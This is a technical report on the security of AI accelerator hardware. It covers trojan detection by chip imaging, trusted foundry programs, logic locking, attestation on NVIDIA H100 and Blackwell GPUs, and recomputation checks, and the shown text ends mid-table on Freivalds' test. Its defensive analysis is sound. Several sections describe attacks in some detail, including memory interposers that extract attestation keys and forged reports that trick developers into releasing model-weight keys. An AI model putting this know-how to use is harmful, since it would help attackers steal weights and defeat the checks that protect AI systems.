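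*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST, 2026) describes imaging a 130-nanometer chip in an ordinary laboratory, using X-rays produced by a modified electron microscope. The team first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometers. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of it in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough for similar quality. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometers, which is too coarse to show the transistors in a current accelerator.

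### From test chips to accelerators

NVIDIA's H100, a data center GPU announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and an area of 814 square millimeters, almost 850 times the area of Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometer chip. At the speed they imaged that chip, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of the H100. Several microscopes could share the work, and faster ones exist, but the H100's smaller features would require more detailed images.

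At the rate found on the 28-nanometer chip, a chip with 10 billion cells would also produce about 2.5 million false alarms. The record X-ray image covers an even smaller area, and it would take roughly 40 million samples of that size to cover an H100. For now, an inspector could examine selected parts of an accelerator, such as the memory controller, in detail, but would have to decide in advance where a trojan is likely to be.

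### Inspecting a sample of chips

Because detailed imaging usually destroys the chip, an inspector can examine only a sample and has to draw conclusions about the rest. If a share *f* of the chips contains a trojan and the inspector examines *k* randomly chosen chips perfectly, the chance of missing every altered chip is:

*P(miss) = (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 1% of the chips are altered (*f* = 1%) and the inspector examines 300 (*k* = 300), the chance of missing every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one chip in a shipment of 100,000 is altered, inspecting 300 gives a 0.3% chance of finding it.

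Real inspections can also miss an altered chip. If each inspection had only a 50% chance of recognizing one, the chance of finding none in the first example would rise from 5% to 22%.

A foundry can make a trojan harder to find by altering only some of the chips in a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) notes that this requires extra masks, but the expense may be worthwhile for a valuable target. Sampling is particularly weak against someone who swaps a few chips on their way to a particular customer. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because a dishonest supplier could provide only clean chips.

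If the trojan was in the original design, the inspector needs to examine only one chip, but then faces the golden-reference problem.

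## Trusted foundry programs, known cases and the question of likelihood

Inspecting finished chips is slow and often destroys them, so governments have mostly tried to control who makes the chips instead. A trusted foundry is a chip factory that a government has vetted for sensitive work. The best-documented program is American. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the Defense Department, decides which companies qualify. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War.)

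### How accreditation works

DMEA accredits companies rather than individual chips. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, trust comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. Companies can qualify for design, mask making, manufacturing, packaging, testing and several related services. They must maintain a chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect designs from reverse engineering. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, testified in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) that buildings and staff also need security clearances.

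Military buyers have to use an accredited supplier for chips that are custom-made or adapted for a particular military purpose. The rule doesn't cover standard commercial products, which include the GPUs in most AI data centers.

Accreditation makes tampering harder but can't rule it out. The US National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* guidance (2022) lists a single American with a security clearance as a possible but "difficult" point of access for an attacker.

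### From IBM to a mix of suppliers

The program began in 2004, after a senior Pentagon official called for a strategy to secure the supply of chips for weapons and intelligence systems. IBM became the only provider of secure foundry services, under a ten-year contract. By 2007, the program had expanded to design, assembly, testing and packaging companies (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). Accreditation let these companies bid for government work but didn't guarantee them any.

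By August 2014, the program had 64 accredited suppliers, but GAO found that only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met the department's needs. Two months later, IBM announced it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment, and a US subsidiary of GlobalFoundries took over the contract.

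In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7-nanometer generation. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program?* reported that this left US defense companies with no secure domestic production below 14 nanometers. The Pentagon could do little about the decision because it buys small numbers of unusual chips, and GAO had already concluded that the Pentagon's requirements have very little influence on the commercial market.

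GlobalFoundries is still a central supplier. It received another ten-year contract in 2023, for chips at 12 nanometers and larger. In April 2026, DMEA placed a one-year order worth up to $26.5 million with the company's US subsidiary for work in Vermont, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

Others have joined it. Chen and Shen, in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, put the number of accredited companies at 83. They include onsemi, whose factory in East Fishkill, New York, qualified in October 2024, as I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reported. IBM has also returned in a different role, designing a trusted enclave within a commercial manufacturing environment under a $576 million contract from 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IBM continues work to establish trusted semiconductor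 foundry technology* (2024).

### Evidence in place of a vetted site

Because the newest factories are mostly outside the program, the Pentagon has been looking for ways to use chips from suppliers it hasn't accredited. Congress set a deadline of January 2021 for new security standards. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that the department had missed the deadline and was still writing the rules for "quantifiable assurance", its term at the time for measuring confidence in a chip.

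The Department of Defense instruction *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, allows buyers to rely on accredited suppliers, on "evidence-based assurance" or on another risk-based method that a senior official has approved. Relevant evidence includes test results, the chip's security features and how the program manages purchased IP cores. Custom chips must still come from an accredited supplier when one is available.

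Blessing doubts that these rules change much in practice. The department has often waived its requirements because of cost or schedule, and officials can also waive parts of the 2025 instruction.

The technical guidance is also incomplete. In August 2026, the NSA published a catalog of threats to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are custom chips designed for one purpose. The catalog has 18 categories, ranging from design requirements to purchased IP cores and design software. The agency also recommended protections for the lowest of three levels of assurance, in the first of three planned reports, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The NSA had covered all three levels for FPGAs by mid-2023.

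The Pentagon is relying mainly on Intel for the newest chip generations. The RAMP-C program, which began in 2021, paid companies to design and test prototypes on Intel's 18A process. Intel has completed that program and describes its successor, Secure Enclave, as the route to large-scale production for the government. Secure Enclave is worth up to $3 billion, and Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, reported that it would serve specifically military needs. In summer 2026, DMEA also invited bids for up to $500 million in contracts with foundries in the continental United States. Jamison (2026), in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*, explains that terms agreed in advance would let military programs start work with a foundry sooner.

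### Splitting, locking and tracking chips

Another approach is to make an untrusted foundry safe to use. Merritt reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (2017) that the Pentagon was backing several technologies for this purpose and hoped to have access to advanced factories by 2019. US agencies have funded at least three methods.

**Split manufacturing** divides production between two factories. An advanced commercial foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. The commercial foundry doesn't see many of the connections between gates, which should make it harder to copy the design or tailor a trojan to it. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a program on the idea in 2011.

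Two years later, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed that the hidden wiring is often easy to guess. They reconstructed 96% of the missing connections in standard test circuits, using clues such as the distance between gates, since layout software usually places connected gates close together. Designers can rearrange the gates to mislead an attacker, but this makes the chip somewhat slower or larger. The trusted factory also needs equipment that can continue another company's wafers accurately, and if a chip fails, it may be hard to tell which factory was at fault. Someone at the commercial foundry could still do crude damage without knowing what the circuit is for.

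**Logic locking** adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which the designer loads after manufacture. For example, an added gate might pass a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and invert it if the bit is 1. The foundry has the whole circuit but not the key, so it doesn't know exactly what the circuit does. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded research on logic locking.

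In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik broke most of the locked circuits they tested. They assumed that the attacker has the locked design and can buy a working chip. Their software looks for an input that would give different outputs under different keys, checks the working chip's output for that input, and discards every key that would produce a different one. A 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion possible values, but a single well-chosen input can eliminate a huge number of them. Newer schemes resist this attack by making a wrong key cause errors on very few inputs. But a chip with the wrong key then works almost normally, and researchers have found ways to remove some of these protections.

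**Component tracking** is meant to detect counterfeits and substitutions after manufacture. DARPA's SHIELD program, launched in 2014, aimed to build a tag that manufacturers would put inside another chip's package. The tag would be a chip a tenth of a millimeter wide, costing less than a cent, with an encryption key and sensors that reveal tampering. An inspector could read it with a probe, which would help identify old chips relabeled as new. But the tag has no electrical connection to the other chip, so it can't show whether that chip contains a trojan. The approach also depends on manufacturers installing the tags and buyers checking them.

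All these methods protect an honest designer from someone later in the supply chain, so they don't help if the trojan is in the original design or in a purchased IP core.

### What the programs cover for AI accelerators

TSMC makes most leading accelerators in Taiwan. It has also begun making some NVIDIA chips in Arizona, and in October 2025 the two companies presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. At the time, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung, the largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, make most of it in South Korea.

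The trusted programs therefore have little influence over the chips that run frontier models. IDA, a US research institute that advises the government, has warned that the Army has few trusted sources for leading-edge chips, including those for AI. Secure Enclave may help with chips that the military designs for itself. NVIDIA ran test chips on Intel's 18A process with RAMP-C money and later bought $5 billion of Intel stock, but the deal did not commit NVIDIA to making its chips at Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*.

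The official guidance doesn't fit large accelerators well either. The NSA's August 2026 reports mainly cover packages with a single piece of silicon, as Rambus, which sells chip security technology, points out. Firmware and packages with several chips are outside their main scope. A data center GPU has firmware, and its package contains stacks of memory as well as the processor. In 2022, the NSA listed guides for commercial off-the-shelf chips as available or planned, but its list of publications, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, doesn't include one.

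Moving production to the United States would reduce the number of foreign workers and shippers who could tamper with a chip, but a factory in Arizona works from the same layout as one in Taiwan. If an IP core in that layout contains a trojan, both factories will build it into the chip. Moving production doesn't make the firmware safer either. The NSA has published procedures for reviewing purchased cores, but a customer who buys a finished GPU normally can't carry them out.

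### The public record

No one has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit in a commercial AI accelerator. China has raised suspicions about NVIDIA's H20, but NVIDIA denies them. The best-known allegations concern other kinds of hardware.

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses. Actel had designed the chip before Microsemi bought the company. Using a sensitive method of power analysis, the researchers extracted a secret key that gave access to undocumented functions. They said this access let them read and change parts of the chip's configuration that should have been locked. Microsemi replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass users' security, and that the chip's factory testing facility was disabled in the devices it shipped.

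The researchers had not shown that a foundry or a foreign government added the function, although some early headlines blamed China. The dispute was mainly about the function's purpose. If Microsemi's explanation is right, it was a poorly protected test function rather than a trojan. Of these cases, this one provides the strongest technical evidence about a chip, because the researchers worked on the device itself and described their method.

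Bloomberg made a much bigger claim with much less public evidence in its reports on Supermicro, a US server maker. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture in China, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied on unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro later said an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware on its boards.

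Bloomberg published a second report in February 2021 that cited more sources and described earlier incidents, some involving altered firmware. Supermicro rejected that report too. No one has publicly produced a tampered board. The attack is technically possible, but the reports remain unsubstantiated. They also concerned an extra component on a circuit board rather than a change inside a chip.

The evidence for interception in transit is much stronger. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe NSA staff diverting network equipment on its way to surveillance targets, installing hidden implants and sending it on. Photographs published in 2014 show staff opening a Cisco package. The NSA didn't confirm the details and said its interest in a technology depends on whether foreign intelligence targets use it. Cisco denied helping, and its chief executive complained to President Obama.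 Many of the implants were in firmware, which is easier to change than a chip and lets the attacker target a particular customer.

Counterfeit chips are common, but counterfeiters usually want money. They may sell chips from scrapped electronics as new, or label a cheap part as an expensive one. In 2008, the FBI reported about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco network components in the United States, some of them in military and government systems. Cisco said it found no sign of re-engineering in the counterfeits it examined. A US Senate investigation in 2012 found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the defense supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Osborne (2026) says in *AI's hidden attack surface* that the problem continues. These cases show that unauthorized parts can get past buyers who have strong reasons to check, but they are not evidence of trojans.

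### Judging likelihood by cost and usefulness

The NSA has no confirmed cases to count, so it estimates the likelihood of an attack from its cost and usefulness to a hostile state. Its three levels of assurance are cumulative, and each higher level adds protection against less likely threats.

| | Level 1: most likely | Level 2 | Level 3: least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
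| Technology | Already public | Could be developed with little risk of failure | Feasible, but may not exist yet |
| Effort | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national program |
| Effect | Disables or subverts a system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Control | Attacker can aim and time it | Works on only some systems, which the attacker can't choose | Hard to aim or predict |

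Some of the definitions are broad. A foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain counts as an available point of access, and published academic research counts as public technology. By these standards, a hostile state with influence over an IP vendor already has some of what it needs to insert a trojan.

The published attacks on accelerators would fall at different levels. The traffic-sign trojan requires access to both the chip's design and the finished device, so it is at least level 2. Tampering that makes a chip wear out early belongs at level 3, because the attacker can't control when the errors begin or which answers they affect.

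The table measures an attacker's opportunity but doesn't measure how often states try. Simpler ratings don't measure that either. For example, CAPEC, a public catalog of attack patterns, rates the malicious alteration of a custom chip's requirements as low in likelihood and high in severity.

### The case that it is unlikely

An attacker who can infiltrate a chip company could probably break into an AI developer's servers for less money. A trojan also takes years to reach a data center and may arrive after the developer has moved to a different chip.

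Discovery would also harm the attacker. An attacker can often delete malicious software, but can't recall a circuit from thousands of chips, any of which an investigator might examine. Proof of deliberate tampering could ruin a foundry or chip designer, which depends on its customers' confidence. A government that ordered the tampering might lose one of its country's most valuable industries. Chips of the same design also go to many customers, so a general trojan could affect the attacker's own country and its allies.

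The public record offers this side some support. In the best-documented case of government tampering, the NSA intercepted selected shipments and did not need to alter a mass-produced chip.

### The case that a state might do it anyway

A trojan lasts as long as the chip, and its effects can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. A state that expects AI to affect its military and economic position might think lasting access to a rival's models is worth years of work.

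The threat of ruin is also a weaker deterrent if the supplier doesn't know about the trojan. One engineer or a small IP vendor could insert it, and the larger company could truthfully deny involvement.

States have made comparable investments before. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970, and for decades sold governments machines whose codes they could break. In 2024, Israel detonated explosives in pagers that it had sold to Hezbollah through front companies. In both operations, the state controlled the product and knew who was buying it, which makes them very different from hiding a circuit in a GPU for the general market. Still, they are good evidence that a government might go to this much trouble and that customers might not find out soon.

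This side also argues that the lack of confirmed trojans means little when so few people look. Suppose that *p* is the probability, before any inspection, that a particular chip design contains a trojan, and *d* is the chance that existing checks would have found it. If the checks find nothing and never raise false alarms, the probability becomes:

*P(trojan | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

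If *p*, the probability of a trojan before testing, is 10% and *d*, the kind of trojan's chance of being caught by the checks, is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If *d* is only 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows either value for a commercial accelerator. For a crude trojan, *d* may be fairly high, because customers run these chips constantly and would notice frequent errors. For a trojan with a rare trigger, *d* is probably very low, because people can inspect only a little of a large chip in detail.

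The argument about absence is sound, but it isn't evidence that trojans exist. It leaves the original estimate of *p* almost unchanged, and that estimate depends on the attacker. For criminals and most competitors, attacking software is clearly better. A trojan makes more sense for a state that already has influence over a supplier and wants access to a target whose software is well protected. For now, software attacks are probably cheap enough that few states need an alternative. If AI companies reach the security levels they are now planning for, the cost difference will shrink and hardware will become a more attractive target.

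## What a chip's signed statement proves

Most people who rely on an accelerator can't inspect its circuits or vet the factory that made it. Attestation is a much easier check. The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this works on NVIDIA's H100. Most of the firmware is closed, so they had to infer some details by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

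### From a secret key to a signed report

NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. Only a security processor on the chip can read the key. NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The component at the start of such a chain is called the **root of trust**. Nothing checks it, so everyone who relies on the chain has to assume it works as intended.

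The chip also measures its firmware and settings by computing a hash of each. It combines its secret key with some of these measurements to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. Each report has 64 records for the hashes of measured components.

AMD's server processors measure a whole virtual machine in a similar way, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*. The processor loads the machine's initial memory in small blocks called pages and updates a running hash *D* after each one:

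*Dᵢ = H(Dᵢ₋₁, H(contentsᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)*

Here *H* is the hash function. Each value depends on the one before it, so changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value.

To check an H100, the verifier goes through four steps:

1. It confirms that a chain of five certificates connects the key that signed the report to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.
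2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the measurements in the report.

A verifier also needs to know that the report is new, so it sends a random number that has to appear in the signed report. AMD's reports have a 64-byte field for it.

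NVIDIA supplies the keys, certificates, revocation records and reference values. A successful check therefore shows that a GPU matches NVIDIA's own records, which gives little assurance to someone who distrusts NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as a check that typically happens once, at start-up. After the check succeeds, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights.

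### What confidential computing encrypts

Attestation and encryption are the two halves of confidential computing. Confidential computing means running code in a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

A GPU can't provide this protection alone. It needs a server processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, never has the key. Data for the GPU usually passes through shared memory encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

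| Where the data is | Hopper GPUs | Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Server's main memory | Encrypted by the server processor | Encrypted by the server processor |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| High-bandwidth memory in the GPU's package | Readable | Probably readable |
| Arithmetic units | Readable | Readable |

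Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, but the researchers couldn't test this because no cloud company yet offered the chip in confidential-computing mode. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, writes that the memory stays unencrypted. Tinfoil's account is more recent and fits better with *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which describes encrypted links between GPUs as the change in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. Unlike other Blackwell cards, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has memory chips outside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA's release notes state that the card encrypts traffic to them.

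Leaving data readable inside the package is a reasonable choice against most thieves, who would probably destroy the chip by opening it. But a trojan in the GPU is already inside the package, so it wouldn't need to open it to reach the data.

The GPU also blocks the host from reading most of its internal state. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers, which hold its settings and status. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 locations did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those locations contain.

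The researchers also found some unencrypted information about the commands passing between the driver and the GPU. An attacker who controls the host could watch this activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands without being able to read them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Confidential computing is fast enough for ordinary use. In NVIDIA's test on Blackwell Ultra GPUs with a Qwen model of 397 billion weights, it reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

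### What a valid report establishes

A valid report establishes that a key certified by the chip's maker signed a particular set of measurements. If the measurements match the reference values, the verifier can conclude that the chip started with the expected firmware and software. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Asad and colleagues set out for AMD's processors:

- the maker did not build a backdoor into the silicon, and keeps its own signing keys safe;
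- the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws;
- whoever physically holds the running machine does not attack the hardware;
- the customer's own program is sound, since a hash identifies a program without showing that it is safe.

They describe the result as trading trust in many parties "for concentrated trust in one".

| Problem | Would a report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Counterfeit chip | Yes, because it has no certified key |
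| Altered or outdated GPU firmware | Yes, if the verifier checks the measurements |
| Different software at start-up | Yes, if the measurements cover it |
| Weights changed while the model is running | No |
| Trojan in the arithmetic circuits or memory controller | No |
| Trojan in the root of trust | Not reliably |
| Device fitted between the processor and its memory | Not reliably |

The chip hashes firmware and software, but it can't hash its own transistors. If an accelerator with attestation contained the traffic-sign trojan, which replaced 30 weights as the chip loaded them, the firmware would still be genuine and every measurement would match. The report would be accurate, but the model would still misread the sign.

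A trojan in the root of trust could be worse, because it could falsify the report itself. It might sign the expected hashes no matter what firmware the chip had loaded, or leak the secret key. The verifier would receive a valid signature in either case.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that vendors' methods let customers detect any meaningful modification made during shipping. That claim is too broad if it refers to attestation alone. Attestation can reveal a substituted chip or changed firmware, but not a circuit that someone altered before the maker installed the chip's key.

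The measurements also don't normally cover the model. AMD's start-up measurement leaves out files that the virtual machine opens later, which usually include the weights. A developer can have the measured program hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in the report. The developer would then know which weights the program loaded, but wouldn't detect a later change to them in memory.

### Reading and altering encrypted memory

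In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Current server processors encrypt everything that passes through the interposer, but they do so deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values and sometimes work out what they represent.

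| Attack | Type of memory | Reported cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Less than €50 | Extracted protected data; could alter or replay encrypted memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Less than $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Less than $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and forged reports |

All three attacks need physical access to the server. **Battering RAM** works on Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs, and on AMD's SEV-SNP. It uses a device called an interposer. According to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the interposer can be switched to malicious behavior after start-up, when it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. A start-up check is therefore unlikely to catch it. AMD's firmware already performs such a check, added in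 response to an earlier attack of this type.

WireTap is a passive attack. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) points out that neither attack relies on a software bug.

Some of the WireTap researchers then extended the method to newer memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the operating system, as the server's owner normally does.

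The team extracted an Intel key from a machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign any SGX or TDX report, including reports for programs running without protection.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature called ciphertext hiding that stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. Asad and colleagues write that the feature closes this leak on current processors. It does so for software on the server, but an interposer reads the memory connection directly. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine with the feature in place.

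### The effect on GPU attestation

A customer who rents a confidential GPU normally checks two reports, one from the server processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement for Intel's TDX. The processor's report covers the virtual machine that controls the GPU and holds the customer's data before it reaches the GPU.

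Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The combination passed NVIDIA's attestation even though the workload ran without any protection. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a front end for a language model.

The weakness is in the connection between the two reports, which depends on the server processor. The SL5 draft listed this dependence among the shortcomings of current accelerators. The researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU or break the GPU's own encryption.

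A developer who trusted the forged report would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and its operator could then copy the model's weights. The poster does not describe this kind of theft.

### Extracting a key without touching the machine

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone, without an interposer. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which the management controller can provide.

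AMD's design gives each firmware version its own signing key. The processor derives these keys by hashing the root secret repeatedly, so someone who steals an old version's key can't calculate a newer one. But the root secret produces all of the keys, so an attacker who has it can forge a report from a fully updated machine.

The attack started from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details and that nobody had publicly shown to be exploitable. AMD published a security notice, and Asad and colleagues report that the company has patched this initial flaw. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, but it shows that the boundary between remote and physical attackers depends on the security processor having no serious flaws.

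### Are physical attacks the maker's problem?

Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's position on the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to an attack by a team that included KU Leuven researchers.

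The makers have practical reasons for this. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the encryption hardware in existing processors. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued that version partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

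Critics reply that an operator who owns the machine already has physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that the technology should protect against exactly this sort of access. NVIDIA's marketing supports this criticism. *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider", and Nertney and Mandakolathur list stopping interposers on server memory as one of NVIDIA's goals. Yet NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to encrypt that memory, and neither company accepts that goal.

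The makers sometimes fix attacks that the exclusion covers. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, which AMD chose to fix in December 2025.

The exclusion is defensible if the manufacturer states it clearly and customers know who holds their machines, but less so when a product's main selling point is that customers needn't trust the operator.

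### Who is still protected

Cloud customers still get substantial protection against remote attackers. Someone who hacks the hypervisor, or another customer who escapes their own virtual machine, can't simply read the protected memory. The Milan attack is an exception, so customers should avoid using Milan-generation chips for valuable secrets.

Protection from the cloud company is weaker. Asad and colleagues point out that one company usually runs both the hypervisor and the building. A customer who distrusts the company as a software operator must therefore still trust it as a physical host. This makes sense if the customer is worried about a compromised server or a rogue administrator with no access to the machine room, but not if the company itself is the adversary.

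Developers who install a valuable model on a customer's premises have little protection from a determined operator. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing for such installations, citing work by Dell and SpaceXAI. Users of decentralized networks that let anyone contribute a server if it passes attestation also have little protection. A government that wants to check the chips in an AI company's own data center faces the same problem.

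### Proving who holds the machine

Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so some proposals add evidence of who has custody of it. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organization records the unique identifier of each processor in its buildings and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the usual attestation report and then looks for a certificate with the same identifier. An attacker using a key stolen from a processor without a certificate fails the second check. The extra step took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors.

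Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own products. AMD's is mainly for cloud companies that register with it. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, connects the report to a trusted platform module (TPM), which is either a separate security component in the server or a software version of one.

All of these depend on the organization guarding its machines. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company, explicitly excludes both attackers who can reach those machines and hardware compromised in the supply chain. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends that a neutral company host any machine whose report has to settle a dispute, so that neither side has access to it.

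### Open designs and independent roots

Shen and Qin describe AMD's security processor as a proprietary black box. An open design would let outsiders look for flaws and hidden circuits before anyone relied on the chip. OpenTitan, the best-known open design project, began at Google in 2019 and publishes the design of a complete security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. It is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into larger chips such as processors and GPUs.

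A root of trust is a good candidate for an open design because it is far smaller than a GPU, which makes review and formal verification more practical. The published design can also serve as a golden reference, although somebody still has to compare finished chips with it. Reviewing an open root of trust provides no information about closed circuits elsewhere on the chip.

Another idea is to rely on several roots from different makers. Whether this helps depends on how the system combines them. Suppose that two roots each have a 10% chance of being compromised, and that the chances are independent. If the attacker must compromise both to deceive the verifier, the risk is:

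*p₁p₂ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%*

If compromising either one is enough, the risk is:

*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%*

Confidential computing on a GPU is closer to the second case, because the customer's data passes through both the server processor and the GPU. TEE.fail had to defeat only one of these two chips.

The H100 has a limited form of the first arrangement. On boards with a separate security chip from Microchip, that chip and permanent code in the GPU both check the same early firmware. This helps if one checker is faulty, but both would accept malicious firmware with a valid signature. Neither examines the arithmetic circuits.

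Sakurai argues against requiring an additional root of trust such as a TPM, because it brings its own weaknesses and slows attestation. Researchers have attacked some TPMs without physical access. The objection is strongest when attestation simply depends on one more component, and weaker when the two roots check each other. The roots also have to be independent, and two chips with different brand names may come from the same foundry or share an IP core.

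## Checking results without trusting the chip

Attestation covers the software a chip started with, but not its arithmetic. Recomputation checks the arithmetic by repeating some or all of a calculation on other hardware, ideally from a different designer and factory, and comparing the results. If the traffic-sign trojan caused a model to classify a stop sign as "right of way", the same model on a clean chip would still classify it as "stop".

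Recomputation can reveal a problem even if the verifier doesn't know its cause or location. A trojan, a bit flipped by Rowhammer and a tampered math library can all make the recomputed output differ from the recorded one, so recomputation also helps with the integrity gap. It requires a record of the input and output, and normally a separate copy of the weights.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Checking the result of a multiplication can be much faster than repeating it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for doing this in 1977.

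Suppose a chip multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. The verifier picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones and compares *A(Br)* with *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two always match.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of *r*:

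| *r* | *A(Br)* | *Cr* | Does the wrong product pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Yes |
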